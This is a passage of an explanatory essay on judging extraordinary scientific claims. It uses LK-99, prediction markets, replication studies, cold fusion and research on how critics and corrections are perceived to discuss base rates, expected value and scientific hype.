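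Alexander's second judgment also rests on weak evidence of expert opinion, namely that the smartest physicists he knew were very sceptical. Nobody had polled specialists in July 2023, and one commenter on The Intrinsic Perspective objected that many experts had found the claim plausible and that this was why laboratories rushed to test it. But the test was cheap enough to be worth running even if the claim was very unlikely to be true. The specialists quoted in the press in the first week were mostly doubtful or cautious, and none came close to calling the claim an even bet.

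### Do more traders make a better forecast?

Supporters of prediction markets usually blame such failures on the markets being too small. They argue that with more money at stake, informed traders would have more to win and would correct the price faster. Hoel replied that LK-99 showed the opposite, since its market had far more traders than an earlier one about a superconductivity paper in *Nature* but produced a worse forecast. He also asked how much trading would be enough, since the cryptocurrency market is worth trillions of dollars and still has plenty of worthless coins.

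Hoel compared two markets with different questions, which is very thin evidence for a general rule. In Asterisk (2026), a former chief technology officer of Metaculus who now runs a forecasting company analyzed 6,797 Kalshi and Polymarket markets on potentially useful subjects, and the results partly support Hoel. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, those with more trading were more accurate. Among shorter ones, the analysis found no statistically significant relationship between trading volume and accuracy.

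One explanation, offered in Asterisk, is that the busiest markets are often about entertaining subjects, which attract poorly informed traders first and experts later. LK-99 fits this well. The Manifold question stayed open for 17 months, but the price was badly wrong only in the first couple of weeks, when people most wanted to know the answer. By September the market gave novices a good forecast, but they could have got the same one from *Nature*.

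Several commenters defended the markets by pointing out that the people who bet on hype lost their money. The incentives therefore worked in the end. It is less clear whether the next crowd will learn from those losses, because each exciting claim can bring in newcomers who have never lost anything. Hoel added that stock traders can reuse their methods for valuing a company, whereas each scientific question requires a new way to value a contract. This is only partly true for superconductors, since the record of earlier claims gives a reasonable starting price for any new one.

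Chen conceded most of the criticism. He agreed that the LK-99 market was "consistently overoptimistic" and blamed new users from Twitter, whose bets outweighed those of experienced traders for about a week. He compared this with the 2020 US primaries, when Andrew Yang's unusually online supporters raised his price on another site, PredictIt. Chen had reason to know, because he had made the largest profit on the LK-99 market at that point, worth about $2,000.

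He also defended market prices as a useful index of what people online believe, more informative than a poll because people who feel strongly can stake more. He added that markets settle, leaving a public record of who was right, so readers can learn over time whose opinions deserve weight.

Track records are valuable, as Alvin Goldman's advice to novices implies, but LK-99 adds very little to any forecaster's record. A person who bet NO on every claim of a room-temperature superconductor would have won all 25 times so far without knowing any physics. To show that they could recognise a real discovery, they would need a record on questions where the answer is sometimes yes.

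### Controlled tests with published studies

In four projects between 2015 and 2019, researchers tested whether scientists could predict which published findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences would hold up when another team repeated the experiment. The forecasters answered a survey and then traded in a small prediction market. The replication teams had fixed their methods and definition of success in advance.

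*Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2015) was the first of these studies. It had fewer than 50 active traders in each of two rounds, and each trader received $100 to bet with. If a price above 50% counts as a prediction that a finding would replicate, the markets were right about 29 of 41 psychology findings.

| Project | Findings | Markets correct | Surveys correct |
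|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 41 | 71% | 58% |
| Laboratory economics, 2016 | 18 | 61% | 61% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science*, 2018 | 21 | 86% | 86% |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology), 2019 | 24 | 75% | 67% |

Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) pooled the results in *Predicting replicability*. The markets correctly predicted the outcome for 73% of 103 findings. About half of the findings replicated, so guessing would have been right about half the time. Market prices correlated with the outcomes at 0.58, and average survey answers at 0.56.

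These markets did fairly well with a few dozen traders, while thousands of traders did badly on LK-99. This is probably because the traders in the small markets were researchers who could read the papers, and there was no crowd of excited newcomers to outbid them. The surveys did nearly as well, which suggests that most of the useful information came from choosing the right people and that trading added little. Asking thirty condensed-matter physicists for a probability each in late July 2023 and taking the median might well have beaten every market, at almost no cost.

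The results apply only partly to physics, since none of the four projects covered it. The forecasters also tended to be too optimistic. In the economics project, the average price was about 75%, but only 11 of the 18 findings (61%) replicated.

The biggest difference is the base rate. Suppose a market is right 73% of the time about both true and false findings. A favourable forecast has a likelihood ratio of 0.73/0.27, or 2.7. That raises the probability of a psychology finding from 50% to 73%, but the probability of a room-temperature superconductor only from 2% to about 5%. A forecasting method good enough for ordinary published studies is therefore far too weak to establish an extraordinary claim. If its errors lean towards optimism, the likelihood ratio is even lower.

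### Science markets in 2026

Real-money markets have grown enormously since LK-99, but mostly on other subjects. According to Asterisk, sports account for roughly 90% of trading on Kalshi, and sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections together account for more than 80% on Polymarket. The markets that Asterisk classed as useful became more accurate until early 2025 and then stopped improving.

In June 2026, Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* compared several market prices with specialists' views. On climate, the two were close: Polymarket traders gave 2026 a 34% chance of being the hottest year on record and Kalshi traders gave it 32%, while the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather projected 28%. On disease, the traders looked more like those who bet on LK-99. After a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship in May, the Polymarket price for a declared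 pandemic that year reached 19%, then fell to 5% as the initial alarm faded. A specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the chance of a global outbreak "very, very low".

Traders on the climate question have a long run of data and published projections they can copy. For a new outbreak, as for a new superconductor, they have a vivid story and a base rate that takes some effort to find. Two examples can't establish the pattern, and neither question had been settled by June. But they suggest that a science market deserves more trust when its traders have a good public model to work from, and less when the price has just jumped on dramatic news.

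Richard Borghesi, who studies prediction markets at the University of South Florida, told *Nature* that a market's price may reflect only short-term sentiment "or the way a contract happens to be written". Both problems affected the bets on LK-99.

### Current odds on a room-temperature superconductor

People kept betting on superconductor claims after LK-99 failed. In January 2024 a preprint claimed a Meissner effect near room temperature in a related material, and 1,290 traders bet $460,000 on Polymarket over whether anyone would replicate the result that year.

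Forecasters are more cautious about the longer term. In September 2025, 67 forecasters gave a median date of September 2052 for superconductivity at room temperature and ambient pressure, as shown beside Metaculus' *Will an attempted replication of LK-99 superconductivity be published* (2023). The middle half of their forecasts ran from October 2035 to beyond 2080. They gave such a material a 0.6% chance of commercial use before 2030. A 50% chance within 27 years is about 2.5% a year, if the chance is the same every year.

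Some market prices are harder to reconcile with that. In June 2026, a Kalshi contract, copied in Solflare's *Near room-temperature Meissner effect in 2026?*, was priced at 7%. It pays if a well-ranked journal reports a Meissner effect at 240 K or above, at ambient pressure, before 2027. In April 2026, traders on Manifold's *Will we find a superconductor working at temperature above -100 °C* (2024) gave an 11% chance that a superconductor would work above 173 K at ambient pressure before 2028, and a 21% chance before 2034.

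The Kalshi price looks high, since 240 K is 89 K above the present record and 173 K is only 22 K above it. Differences in the markets' rules may explain part of the gap. Manifold requires an independent laboratory to reproduce the discovery, while Kalshi requires only a published report, so Kalshi's price includes the chance that a journal publishes another mistaken claim.

Low prices in quiet markets also deserve little trust. Traders had traded only about 3,100 mana on the Manifold question. Someone certain that nobody would pass 173 K before 2030 could have bought NO at 88 and collected 100 nearly four years later, a return of about 3.5% a year in play money. With so little to gain from correcting the price, traders could easily have left it at 12% even if they believed the chance was 5%.

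## What technological enthusiasm gets right and wrong

For about a week, traders priced LK-99 several times higher than the record of earlier claims could justify, probably in large part out of hope. Wanting a material to superconduct is no evidence that it does. But a large possible benefit can be a good reason to test a claim, and enthusiasts are often right to want the test even when they overestimate the chance that the claim is true.

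### How hope becomes belief

Many people had serious reasons to want LK-99 to be real. Scientific American's *The Superconductor Sensation Has Fizzled, and That’s Fine* describes how people online and some researchers and journalists presented a room-temperature superconductor as a cure for climate change just after the hottest month on record.

Wanting something can make people expect it. Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is Optimism Real?*, asked American football fans to predict the winner of a single game and promised them either $5 or $50 for a correct answer. Fans were much more likely than neutral participants to predict a win for their favourite team, even with $50 at stake. But fans may also know different things about their team than neutral participants do, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of wanting it to win.

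Guy Mayraz avoided this problem in *Wishful Thinking* (2011) by having participants study charts of past prices and predict a later one. Everyone could earn a bonus for accuracy. Some would also earn more if the price turned out high, and others if it turned out low. Those who gained from high prices predicted higher prices than the others did. The bias was smaller for charts that left less room for doubt, but larger accuracy bonuses did not reduce it.

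Other experiments have failed to find wishful thinking. In *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (1995), Bar-Hillel and Budescu showed people a grid or a jar of beads in two colours and asked how likely a random draw was to produce a particular colour. People who would win money on that colour gave no higher estimates than people who would lose. In another test, people who would profit from a large weekly move in the Dow Jones share index did not think such a move was more likely.

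These results suggest that desire sometimes biases judgment, perhaps most when the evidence is ambiguous. The share-index result doesn't fit that explanation well, because share prices are hard to predict. Still, viewers could interpret a flake half-floating above a magnet in many ways.

Hopeful stories also have to reach people. *The Spread of True and False News Online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) traced about 126,000 chains of tweets from 2006 to 2017 about stories that six fact-checking organisations had judged true or false. People were 70% more likely to retweet the false stories, and the true ones took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. False stories also differed more from what users had recently seen, and replies to them expressed more surprise. This suggests, but does not prove, that novelty helped them spread.

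A later analysis by Juul and Ugander (2021) made the difference look less dramatic, because true and false news spread in almost the same pattern when they compared chains of the same size. The main difference seems to be that false stories are somewhat more contagious. Both analyses cover only stories that fact-checkers had chosen to examine. A real room-temperature superconductor would be just as novel as a false one, so how fast LK-99 spread was weak evidence either way. But its rapid spread did affect what people saw. A levitation video was far more likely to reach them than a list of 25 earlier failures.

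Short videos also seemed to remove the need for expertise, since the many people who can't judge a graph of resistance against temperature could still see a flake standing up on a magnet. But viewers couldn't tell from the videos that a ferromagnetic flake does the same thing.

Desire for the technology doesn't fully explain the excitement about LK-99. Four months earlier, *Nature* had published Ranga Dias's claim about lutetium hydride, which offered a similar prize, and the public had shown much less interest. LK-99 had videos and a recipe simple enough for amateurs, some of whom streamed their attempts on Twitch. It also had an appealing underdog story, since two little-known researchers had started work on the material in 1999 and *Nature* had turned down an early paper. That story was weak evidence for the claim, because people who are wrong can also persevere and be rejected.

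LK-99 also arrived during a quarrel between people who expect technology to solve most of society's problems and people who expect it to cause new ones. For the optimists, a world-changing material made in an ordinary furnace was a perfect example, and sharing the news showed which side they were on. Doubt could look like hostility to progress, even when it came from physicists who had spent decades trying to raise the critical temperature. People who hold a belief partly to show loyalty can lose standing with their own side if they give it up, whatever the evidence on resistance or magnetism. Pessimists can make the same mistake, and those who dismissed LK-99 because its supporters were annoying were right for a bad reason.

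Nobody has measured how much each of these influences contributed to the excitement over LK-99. They could easily have reinforced one another, because people who shared a video out of hope also made the story look more widely accepted.

### When a long shot is worth testing

The enthusiasts' best argument does not require anyone to believe the claim. Suppose that learning early about a true result is worth $10 million. A 2% chance of it is then worth

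0.02 × $10 million = $200,000.

A cheap synthesis might cost $5,000 in materials and staff time. Running it is an excellent bet, even for someone who is 98% sure it will fail.

The $200,000 figure is based on a test that always detects a real superconductor. If we ignore false positives, the likelihood ratio of 0.3 used earlier for a failed replication means that a test would miss a real one 30% of the time. The first test is then worth 70% of $200,000, or $140,000. Each failure makes the claim less likely to be true, which lowers the value of the next test.

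| Failures so far | Probability that the claim is true | Value of the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | $140,000 |
| 1 | 0.61% | $43,000 |
| 2 | 0.18% | $13,000 |
| 3 | 0.055% | $3,900 |
| 4 | 0.017% | $1,200 |

At $5,000 each, only the first three tests are worth running. Raising the prize a hundredfold, to $1 billion, would justify just four more tests, because each failure cuts the odds by 70%. Laboratories that share an incomplete recipe may all fail for the same reason, so in practice a few extra attempts make sense. Even so, the dozens of groups that tried to make LK-99 probably did more than was needed to learn that it was not a superconductor. Some of the later work was still valuable because it explained why the material had looked like one.

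Enthusiasts go wrong when they judge a claim more likely to be true because the discovery would be valuable. A sample's electrical resistance doesn't depend on how useful a superconductor would be. Suppose a discovery would be worth $10 million and has a 2% chance of being real, which makes the opportunity worth $200,000. Someone who feels that 2% is too low for a discovery this important might raise it to 20%. The opportunity then appears to be worth $2 million, and a $1 million test seems worth running. But the $10 million already accounts for the discovery's importance, so raising the probability counts it twice.

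A very large prize can distort a decision even when it is counted only once. A one-in-a-billion chance of gaining $1 quadrillion has an expected value of $1 million. But nobody can reliably tell a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance, which would be worth only $1,000. The money for a test could also fund other long shots, so the test has to be better than those alternatives as well as worth more than it costs.

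The philosopher Huw Price applies this kind of argument to cold fusion, a claimed nuclear source of heat at room temperature. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) argues that investigating a false claim wastes a little time and money, while ignoring a true one could deprive the world of a clean source of energy. He compares sceptics to a ship's crew who demand compelling evidence of icebergs before slowing down. In his view, a 5% chance that cold fusion is real should be more than enough to justify serious attention. Many of his critics accept the principle but think the chance is far below 5%.

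### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton and Stanley Pons of the University of Utah announced at a press conference that they had achieved nuclear fusion on a laboratory bench. They had passed a current between metal electrodes in heavy water, which contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an extra neutron. One electrode was palladium, which absorbs deuterium. They reported more heat than they thought any chemical reaction could produce.

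Atomic nuclei repel each other because they are positively charged, so conventional fusion experiments heat them to millions of degrees to force them together. The missing radiation was another problem. Two deuterium nuclei release about 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules on average when they fuse, so one watt of heat requires

1 / (5.8 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² fusions a second.

About half of these reactions normally emit a neutron. A cell producing one watt should therefore have given off nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to kill an unshielded person in the room within hours. Fleischmann and Pons reported far fewer. To accept their explanation of the heat, physicists had to believe that fusion could happen at room temperature and that it did so in an unfamiliar way.

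Laboratories rushed to repeat the experiment, and most failed. At a meeting of the American Physical Society on 1 May, the Caltech chemist Nathan Lewis gave one of the two most damaging critiques. He argued that hot spots in the cell might have distorted the temperature readings, that it might have stored chemical energy and released it later, and that the pair had run too few control experiments.

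Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, argue that most of these failures were not true replications. They are advocates of the field, and two belong to a team with US government funding to study it. Fleischmann and Pons, who feared a rival would publish first, had not released a full protocol, so other groups had to improvise. The pair also said that only 10% to 20% of their palladium electrodes produced excess heat, but a famous failed attempt at MIT tested only one electrode.

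Enthusiasts are right that the failed MIT test is weak evidence. If only 10% to 20% of electrodes work, a single failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 to 0.9 and should hardly change anyone's mind. Twenty independent failures, however, would have a combined ratio of 0.01 to 0.12, which is strong evidence against the claim. One group also avoided the problem of the missing protocol by testing Fleischmann and Pons's own equipment, and reported in *Nature* in 1990 that it had found no sign of fusion.

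Some good scientists thought cold fusion deserved more work. Paul Chu, a superconductor researcher, co-chaired a workshop on it in October 1989. He and his fellow chair told the *New York Times* that equipment faults and human error could not explain the effects. Chu's long experience of false signals in superconductor research did not guarantee good judgment about heat measurements in cold fusion.

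In November, a US Department of Energy panel reported that it had found no convincing evidence that cold fusion would provide useful energy. It advised against a special research programme but favoured modest support for careful experiments. Its co-chair, the physicist Norman Ramsey, threatened to resign unless the report included his preamble. In it he wrote that even one brief but valid episode of cold fusion would be revolutionary. He also pointed out that supporters could dismiss any failed experiment as having failed for unknown reasons.

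Messinger and colleagues argue that, with so much at stake, the panel should have asked whether there was convincing evidence that cold fusion was *not* real. But Ramsey had already pointed out that no number of failed experiments can meet that standard if supporters can excuse every failure. The panel's actual advice, to fund a few good tests but not a research centre, was close to what an expected-value calculation would recommend for a claim that is unlikely but would be very valuable if true.

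### The believers and the Google experiments

Cold fusion research continued under the name "low-energy nuclear reactions". At a 1993 conference in Hawaii, researchers reported that excess heat appeared almost every time palladium held more than 0.85 deuterium atoms per palladium atom. In 2004, a third of the 18 reviewers in a second Department of Energy assessment were at least somewhat convinced by the evidence for nuclear reactions. But no laboratory produced an experiment that others could repeat on demand.

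Price's forecasts show how easily "worth a look" can become "probably true". In about 2016 he bet several critics that, within three years, at least one of two inventors would produce fairly convincing evidence of a device that gave out substantial excess heat. In 2019 he conceded that one, Andrea Rossi, had not done so, though he thought the other had. In 2022 he gave at least 80% credence to the claims of Clean Planet, a Japanese company that planned to start selling boilers based on its technology in 2023. Yet in 2026 he and his co-authors still described a working prototype reactor as something Clean Planet or another group might one day release.

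Price reached 80% by reasoning that Clean Planet's claims were either true, grossly mistaken or dishonest, not by pointing to the potential benefits. He thought dishonesty very unlikely and gave gross error less than 20%. That probability of error is too low for an extraordinary result without an accepted replication. The physicists who reported faster-than-light neutrinos were honest and careful too, and they overlooked a badly connected cable for years.

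In 2015 Google began funding a $10 million re-examination of cold fusion by about 30 researchers, who kept it quiet until they published in *Nature* in 2019. According to Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019), the researchers examined three kinds of claim.

| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Palladium packed with deuterium produces fusion | Several dozen attempts to exceed 0.875 deuterium atoms per palladium atom | The team passed that level only twice and found no cold fusion |
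| Nickel powder heated in hydrogen gives excess heat | 420 samples, measured with specially built calorimeters (instruments that measure heat) | No excess heat |
| Pulses of plasma drive deuterium into palladium and produce tritium, a by-product of fusion | Runs lasting weeks at a time | No extra tritium |

The nickel result is the most informative. If 1% of such samples produced detectable excess heat, the chance of seeing none in 420 would be 0.99⁴²⁰, or about 1.5%. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 0.7%. These figures apply only to powders and conditions like the team's, but they make the effect that earlier groups had reported unlikely.

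The palladium result is much weaker because the team rarely created the conditions supporters consider necessary. Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues acknowledged this in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019). They found no evidence of cold fusion and considered continued scepticism justified, but they did not think anyone had tested the relevant conditions well enough to rule it out.

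Spending $10 million on these tests was reasonable even for someone who thought cold fusion was almost certainly false. If early knowledge of a usable form were worth $100 billion, and the tests were sure to detect it, the project would break even at a probability of 1 in 10,000. The tests could have missed it, so the real threshold was higher, but it could still have been well below 1%. The project found nothing, but it succeeded as a test, and the spending did not need a positive result to be justified.

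It also produced useful work on hydrogen in metals. In 2025 Curtis Berlinguette's group reported that using electrochemistry to load more deuterium into a palladium target raised its fusion rate by about 15%. An electric field drove deuterium ions into the metal, so this was ordinary, energetic fusion. The experiment used far more energy than it released. The science writer Philip Ball regards the team as vindicated, but in *Has the case for fusion gone cold* he is praising the decision to study hydrogen in palladium, which is no evidence that Fleischmann and Pons were right.

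Other funders followed Google. The European Union awarded about €4 million to one project and €5.7 million to another. In February 2023, the US agency ARPA-E announced $10 million for eight projects (*ARPA-E picks eight teams to prove—or debunk—low-energy nuclear reactions*, Nuclear News, 2023). ARPA-E encouraged applicants to look for radiation instead of relying on heat, because small errors in measuring heat can look like a small excess. It wanted one experiment that any competent laboratory could repeat. In January 2026, Messinger and colleagues described early reports from the programme as promising, but still treated such an experiment as a goal. The size of the potential benefit is not enough to justify each new round of funding, because it was just as large before the earlier tests failed.

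### True discoveries are oversold too

People who are right about a discovery can still be wrong about its uses. Nearly 2,000 physicists tried to get into the "Woodstock of physics" session on the new cuprate superconductors in March 1987, and its 51 talks lasted until 3:15 in the morning. The discovery was real, but several speakers also expected it to transform technology soon. Journalists promised levitating trains and loss-free power lines, and that July President Ronald Reagan told a conference in Washington that superconductivity had brought the world to the threshold of a new age.

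The first difficulty was turning the material into wire. Cuprates are brittle ceramics, and current passes poorly between crystal grains that point in different directions. Manufacturers eventually learned to lay down a thin, carefully aligned film on metal tape, but the tape was expensive. A one-kilometre cuprate cable began carrying power in Essen, Germany, in 2014. In 2021 MIT and Commonwealth Fusion Systems tested a large magnet made with cuprate tape that reached 20 tesla, a field strong enough for a compact fusion reactor. These are real achievements, but they took about three decades. Most MRI scanners still use niobium-titanium, which was in use before anyone discovered the cuprates.

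LK-99's supporters made similar promises for a material that did not work. Even a real room-temperature superconductor would have had to pass several further tests. Scientific American lists some of them: it would have to carry large currents, be flexible enough to make into wire, be cheap to produce, use obtainable ingredients and attract the necessary funding and policies. If each of these five conditions had an even chance of being met, independently of the others, the chance of meeting them all would be

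0.5⁵ = 3.1%.

An application worth $10 billion would then be worth about $310 million on the day someone confirmed the superconductor. A cheap material is more likely to attract funding, so the conditions are not independent and the true figure could be higher. But an expected-value calculation that uses the full $10 billion assumes that every later problem will be solved.

The benefit of a breakthrough can also be smaller than it sounds. The physicist Nadya Mason told Scientific American that power lines lose only about 5% of their energy as heat, so lines that lost none could save no more than that. Pablo Duenas Martinez, who studies clean energy at MIT, was more concerned about batteries, because wind and solar power need storage. He added that utilities could already cut losses by updating old equipment. Susie Speller, a materials scientist at Oxford, was more hopeful about compact wind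 turbines and fusion reactors. A room-temperature superconductor could be extremely valuable and still do little for the climate in the next decade.

### What hype costs and what it brings

Hype wastes some laboratory time, though the amount was modest for LK-99. If fifty groups each assigned two people to it for three weeks, they spent 300 person-weeks, or about six years of one person's work. Through this work, physicists identified the impurity behind the false signals and worked out how to recognise it. They would probably have learned this with fewer attempts, but the recipe took only four days, so they had little reason to coordinate.

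The loss of credibility after cold fusion was more serious. An early press conference attracted attention before other scientists had the details to check the work. When the claim collapsed, the whole subject became disreputable. Messinger and colleagues quote the Caltech physicist David Goodstein, who in 1994 called cold fusion "a pariah field, cast out by the scientific establishment". He observed that mainstream journals almost never published its papers and that researchers in the field avoided criticising one another for fear of helping their opponents. Weak work could then survive alongside careful work, which gave outsiders another reason to stay away.

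Messinger and colleagues mainly blame the critics, especially *Nature*, for this isolation. In 1990 one of the journal's editors asked whether "unrestrained mockery" might have ended the affair sooner. Mockery probably did discourage some reasonable experiments. But the early hype was also to blame, because the original team had promised a revolution while withholding the details needed for a fair test. People who want other scientists to take long shots seriously have particular reason not to oversell them.

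Enthusiasm can also help a cautious field by persuading people to spend years on problems they will probably fail to solve, and by attracting money that ordinary grant committees would not provide. Google's engineers looked at cold fusion again because they thought known sources of clean energy would not be enough. Their hope led to careful experiments and a published negative result. How hopeful researchers are matters less than whether they will design a test their idea could fail and then report what happened.

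### The 2026 search programme

Ambition need not depend on believing any single claim. In 2026, Prasankumar and 15 colleagues, including Chu, proposed an organised search for a room-temperature superconductor. They believe that the goal is "closer than ever before", but they back no particular material and promise no date.

The paper starts from the problem that computers can now predict many materials with high critical temperatures, but laboratories cannot make most of them. One example is Mg₂IrH₆, a compound of magnesium, iridium and hydrogen that should superconduct at a high temperature without extreme pressure. Nobody had demonstrated this when the paper was written.

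Part of the explanation is that a material can be stable in two ways. It is dynamically stable if its atoms return to their places after a small disturbance, like a ball resting in a dip. It is thermodynamically stable if no other arrangement of the same ingredients has lower energy, like a ball at the bottom of the deepest valley. Theorists usually check for the first kind but often neglect the second, which takes much more computing. A material with only the first kind can still exist, as diamond does at ordinary pressure, but its ingredients may form something else in the furnace.

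Under the proposal, theorists would therefore predict both a material's critical temperature and how to make it. Experimenters would try the suggested recipe, record what formed at each stage and send back the results to improve the model. Failed attempts would be useful data. Researchers working on a publicised breakthrough have less reason to report such failures and more reason to keep looking for the one sample that works.

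The second part of the programme concerns known superconductors. Researchers can sometimes raise the critical temperature by adding other elements, applying pressure, joining two materials, making very thin layers or using pulses of light. But they can rarely predict how much a method will help. Pressure, for example, raises the critical temperature of the mercury cuprate Hg-1223 but lowers it in YBCO at its best composition. Prasankumar and colleagues want to understand these methods well enough to combine them.

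The 151 K record set by Deng and colleagues came from the same research programme. *In Search of the Room Temperature Superconductor* (Schoklitsch, 2026) reports that the improvement lasted two weeks after the experiment and appeared in five samples. The new record is only 18 K above the old one and about 144 K short of room temperature, but it is a measured gain.

The proposal deserves some of the caution that applies to other enthusiasts' claims. The investment fund behind it also sponsored the record experiment, and two of the fund's staff co-wrote both papers. The proposal doesn't estimate the search's cost or chance of success, so nobody can yet work out its expected value. Unlike a bet on a single material, though, the search can continue when a candidate fails. A researcher can support the proposal and still give the next announced room-temperature superconductor only a few per cent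 chance of being real.

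## Why critics look cynical, and how doubt can be stated well

A physicist who gives every new claim of a room-temperature superconductor a few per cent chance of being true will say much the same thing each time, and will nearly always be right. People outside the field may wonder whether the physicist looked at the data. Their suspicion is reasonable, because careful doubt and automatic doubt sound alike when almost every claim is false.

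### What being right 98 times out of 100 proves

Suppose teams announce 100 breakthroughs and 2 of them are real. Three critics judge all 100. One always says no, another tosses a coin, and the third studies the data and makes a few mistakes.

| Critic | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Right answers | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says no | 0 of 2 | 98 of 98 | 98 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 1 of 2 | 49 of 98 | 50 | 0 |
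| Studies the data | 2 of 2 | 94 of 98 | 96 | 0.96 |

Skill is the share of true claims a critic accepts minus the share of false claims they accept. A critic who always says no scores zero, as does one who tosses a coin, because neither's answer depends on the claim. The critic who studies the data gives two fewer right answers than the one who always says no, but is the only one of the three worth consulting.

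Now suppose a listener knows that a critic is either the one who always says no or the one who studies the data, and thinks both equally likely. The critic rejects a claim, and it fails. The automatic critic was certain to reject it, while the careful one had a 96% chance of doing so, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the careful critic is 0.96. After 25 failed claims in a row, the ratio is

(94/98)²⁵ ≈ 0.35,

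and the probability that the critic is the careful one has fallen from 50% to 26%. A perfect record of doubting false claims makes a critic look slightly *more* like someone who never reads the papers.

Critics can show that they don't reject every claim automatically by accepting a true one, but nobody has yet had the chance to do that with a room-temperature superconductor at ambient pressure. They can instead show skill on related questions, such as which hydrides will superconduct under pressure, or correctly identify the fault in a false claim. If there are ten plausible faults, someone guessing at random will pick the right one a tenth of the time. A specialist who picks it half the time is five times as likely to be right, so a single correct diagnosis gives a likelihood ratio of 5 in favor of the critic being a specialist rather than a guesser.

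Critics also get unequal credit for being right and blame for being wrong. One way to measure how surprising an event is, in bits, is

surprise = log₂(1/*p*),

where *p* is the probability people gave it beforehand. The failure of a claim with a 2% chance carries 0.03 bits of surprise, and its success carries 5.6. If people's attention follows surprise, the automatic critic's 98 correct answers attract about 2.9 bits of attention in total and the 2 mistakes attract 11.3. The mistakes then outweigh the successes by about four to one in what people remember, even though the critic was right 98% of the time.

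Checking a claim properly also takes time that few employers reward. One specialist complained to Chemistry World that claims that look right to non-experts take "a lot of bandwidth" and come to nothing. Social scientists have a similar problem. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, describes a survey in which researchers agreed that replications were useful but mostly counted on somebody else to do them. A critic who rejects claims without checking them avoids this work and will usually still be right.

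### Clever but unlikeable

Criticism may have the immediate benefit of making the critic seem intelligent. The psychologist Teresa Amabile tested this in two experiments, published in 1983 as "Brilliant but Cruel". She showed people positive and negative excerpts from *New York Times* book reviews, along with versions she had edited to change the verdict but keep the content the same. According to her summary, reproduced in Bakadesuyo's *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*, participants thought the negative reviewers more intelligent, competent and expert, even when independent judges had rated the positive review as better and more forceful. They also liked the negative reviewers less.

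People seem to use this to their advantage. According to Progress Focused's *The cruelty incentive* (2023), Amabile and a colleague had found a year earlier that people judged work more harshly when they felt insecure about their intellectual standing or thought their audience outranked them. Inverse describes another experiment in which participants told to appear smart rated a film and an essay lower than those told to appear likeable.

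More recent experiments on product reviews suggest the opposite. In *Are Critics More Credible?*, Kim and Goodman (2023) ran twelve studies in which people judged the writer of a positive or negative review. They measured credibility as a mixture of expertise and trustworthiness. In one study, 347 students read a review of a blender and rated the one-star reviewer's credibility at 3.60 on average and the five-star reviewer's at 4.31, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. In another, 420 students judged the reviewer of a hiking trail, and the gap was about 0.8 standard deviations. One further study, included for completeness, found no significant difference.

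Kim and Goodman think negative reviewers are penalised because people expect reviews to be favourable, as most online reviews are. They tested this on 372 students. For batteries and chocolates, negative reviewers scored 3.94 and positive ones 4.61. For public parking and the driver's licence office, which people expect others to complain about, negative reviewers scored 4.21 and positive ones 4.24, too close to count as a difference.

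This may explain part of the conflict with Amabile's result, because readers expect a professional book critic to find fault. The reviews also differed in kind, since reviewing a book for a newspaper lets a critic show learning in a way that complaining about a blender does not. Neither set of experiments involved scientific claims, so they only suggest how people judge physicists. If Kim and Goodman are right, a sceptical physicist would lose little credibility among colleagues who expect criticism, but more among people on social media who have just watched a levitation video and expect good news.

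The word "cynic" also causes confusion. Stavrova and Ehlebracht, in *The cynical genius illusion*, use it for someone who believes that self-interest ultimately drives human behaviour. In four studies, they found that people tend to think cynics are more intelligent. But in data on about 200,000 people in 30 countries, cynics generally did worse on tests of cognitive ability and academic skill.

This finding doesn't count against the people who doubted LK-99. Doubting that a sample superconducts is a judgment about lead, copper and voltage contacts, and a physicist can make it while thinking well of everyone involved. The finding is more relevant to someone who assumes that the team behind each new claim wants money or fame. On average, people with such a view of human nature are not cleverer than others, though they may sound shrewd.

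### Why people distrust a correction

Most people heard about LK-99 from journalists, so the closest parallel is research on how readers react when a journalist says a claim is false. *Readers trust journalists less when they debunk rather than confirm claims* (Stein and Meyersohn, 2024) reports two studies. As MediaPost's *What's What?* explains, participants in one read a real fact-check that confirmed or corrected a claim about politics or economics. In the other, they read a report that confirmed or corrected a company's claim about a product.

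In both studies, readers distrusted journalists who corrected claims more than those who confirmed them. Nieman Lab (2024) reports that they also wanted more evidence before believing a correction. Stein and Meyersohn suggest that people sense a social rule against being negative and judge those who break it.

A critic of a physics claim therefore probably starts at a disadvantage with the public and needs to give more detail than a supporter would. The effect may be weaker for claims that people already reject. Stein told PsyPost that readers presumably don't object when a journalist debunks something they strongly believe is untrue. In the first week of LK-99, many readers had plenty of hope but no firm belief, which is closer to the conditions in the experiments. A correction can still be useful when readers distrust it, since other experiments have generally found that corrections make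 people's beliefs more accurate.

### What happens to reputations after a failed replication

In *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016) asked 4,786 American adults to rate an imaginary scientist, Researcher X, who had published an interesting result. Participants then learned what happened next and rated X again. If another researcher failed to replicate the result and X criticised the replication, X's reputation suffered. If X accepted that the result might be wrong, or ran a new study to find out why the results differed, participants thought more highly of X than before.

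| What Researcher X did | Change in perceived ability | Change in perceived ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Saw another researcher replicate the result | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| Failed to replicate their own result and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| Failed to replicate their own result and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| Never followed the result up | −0.50 | −0.40 |

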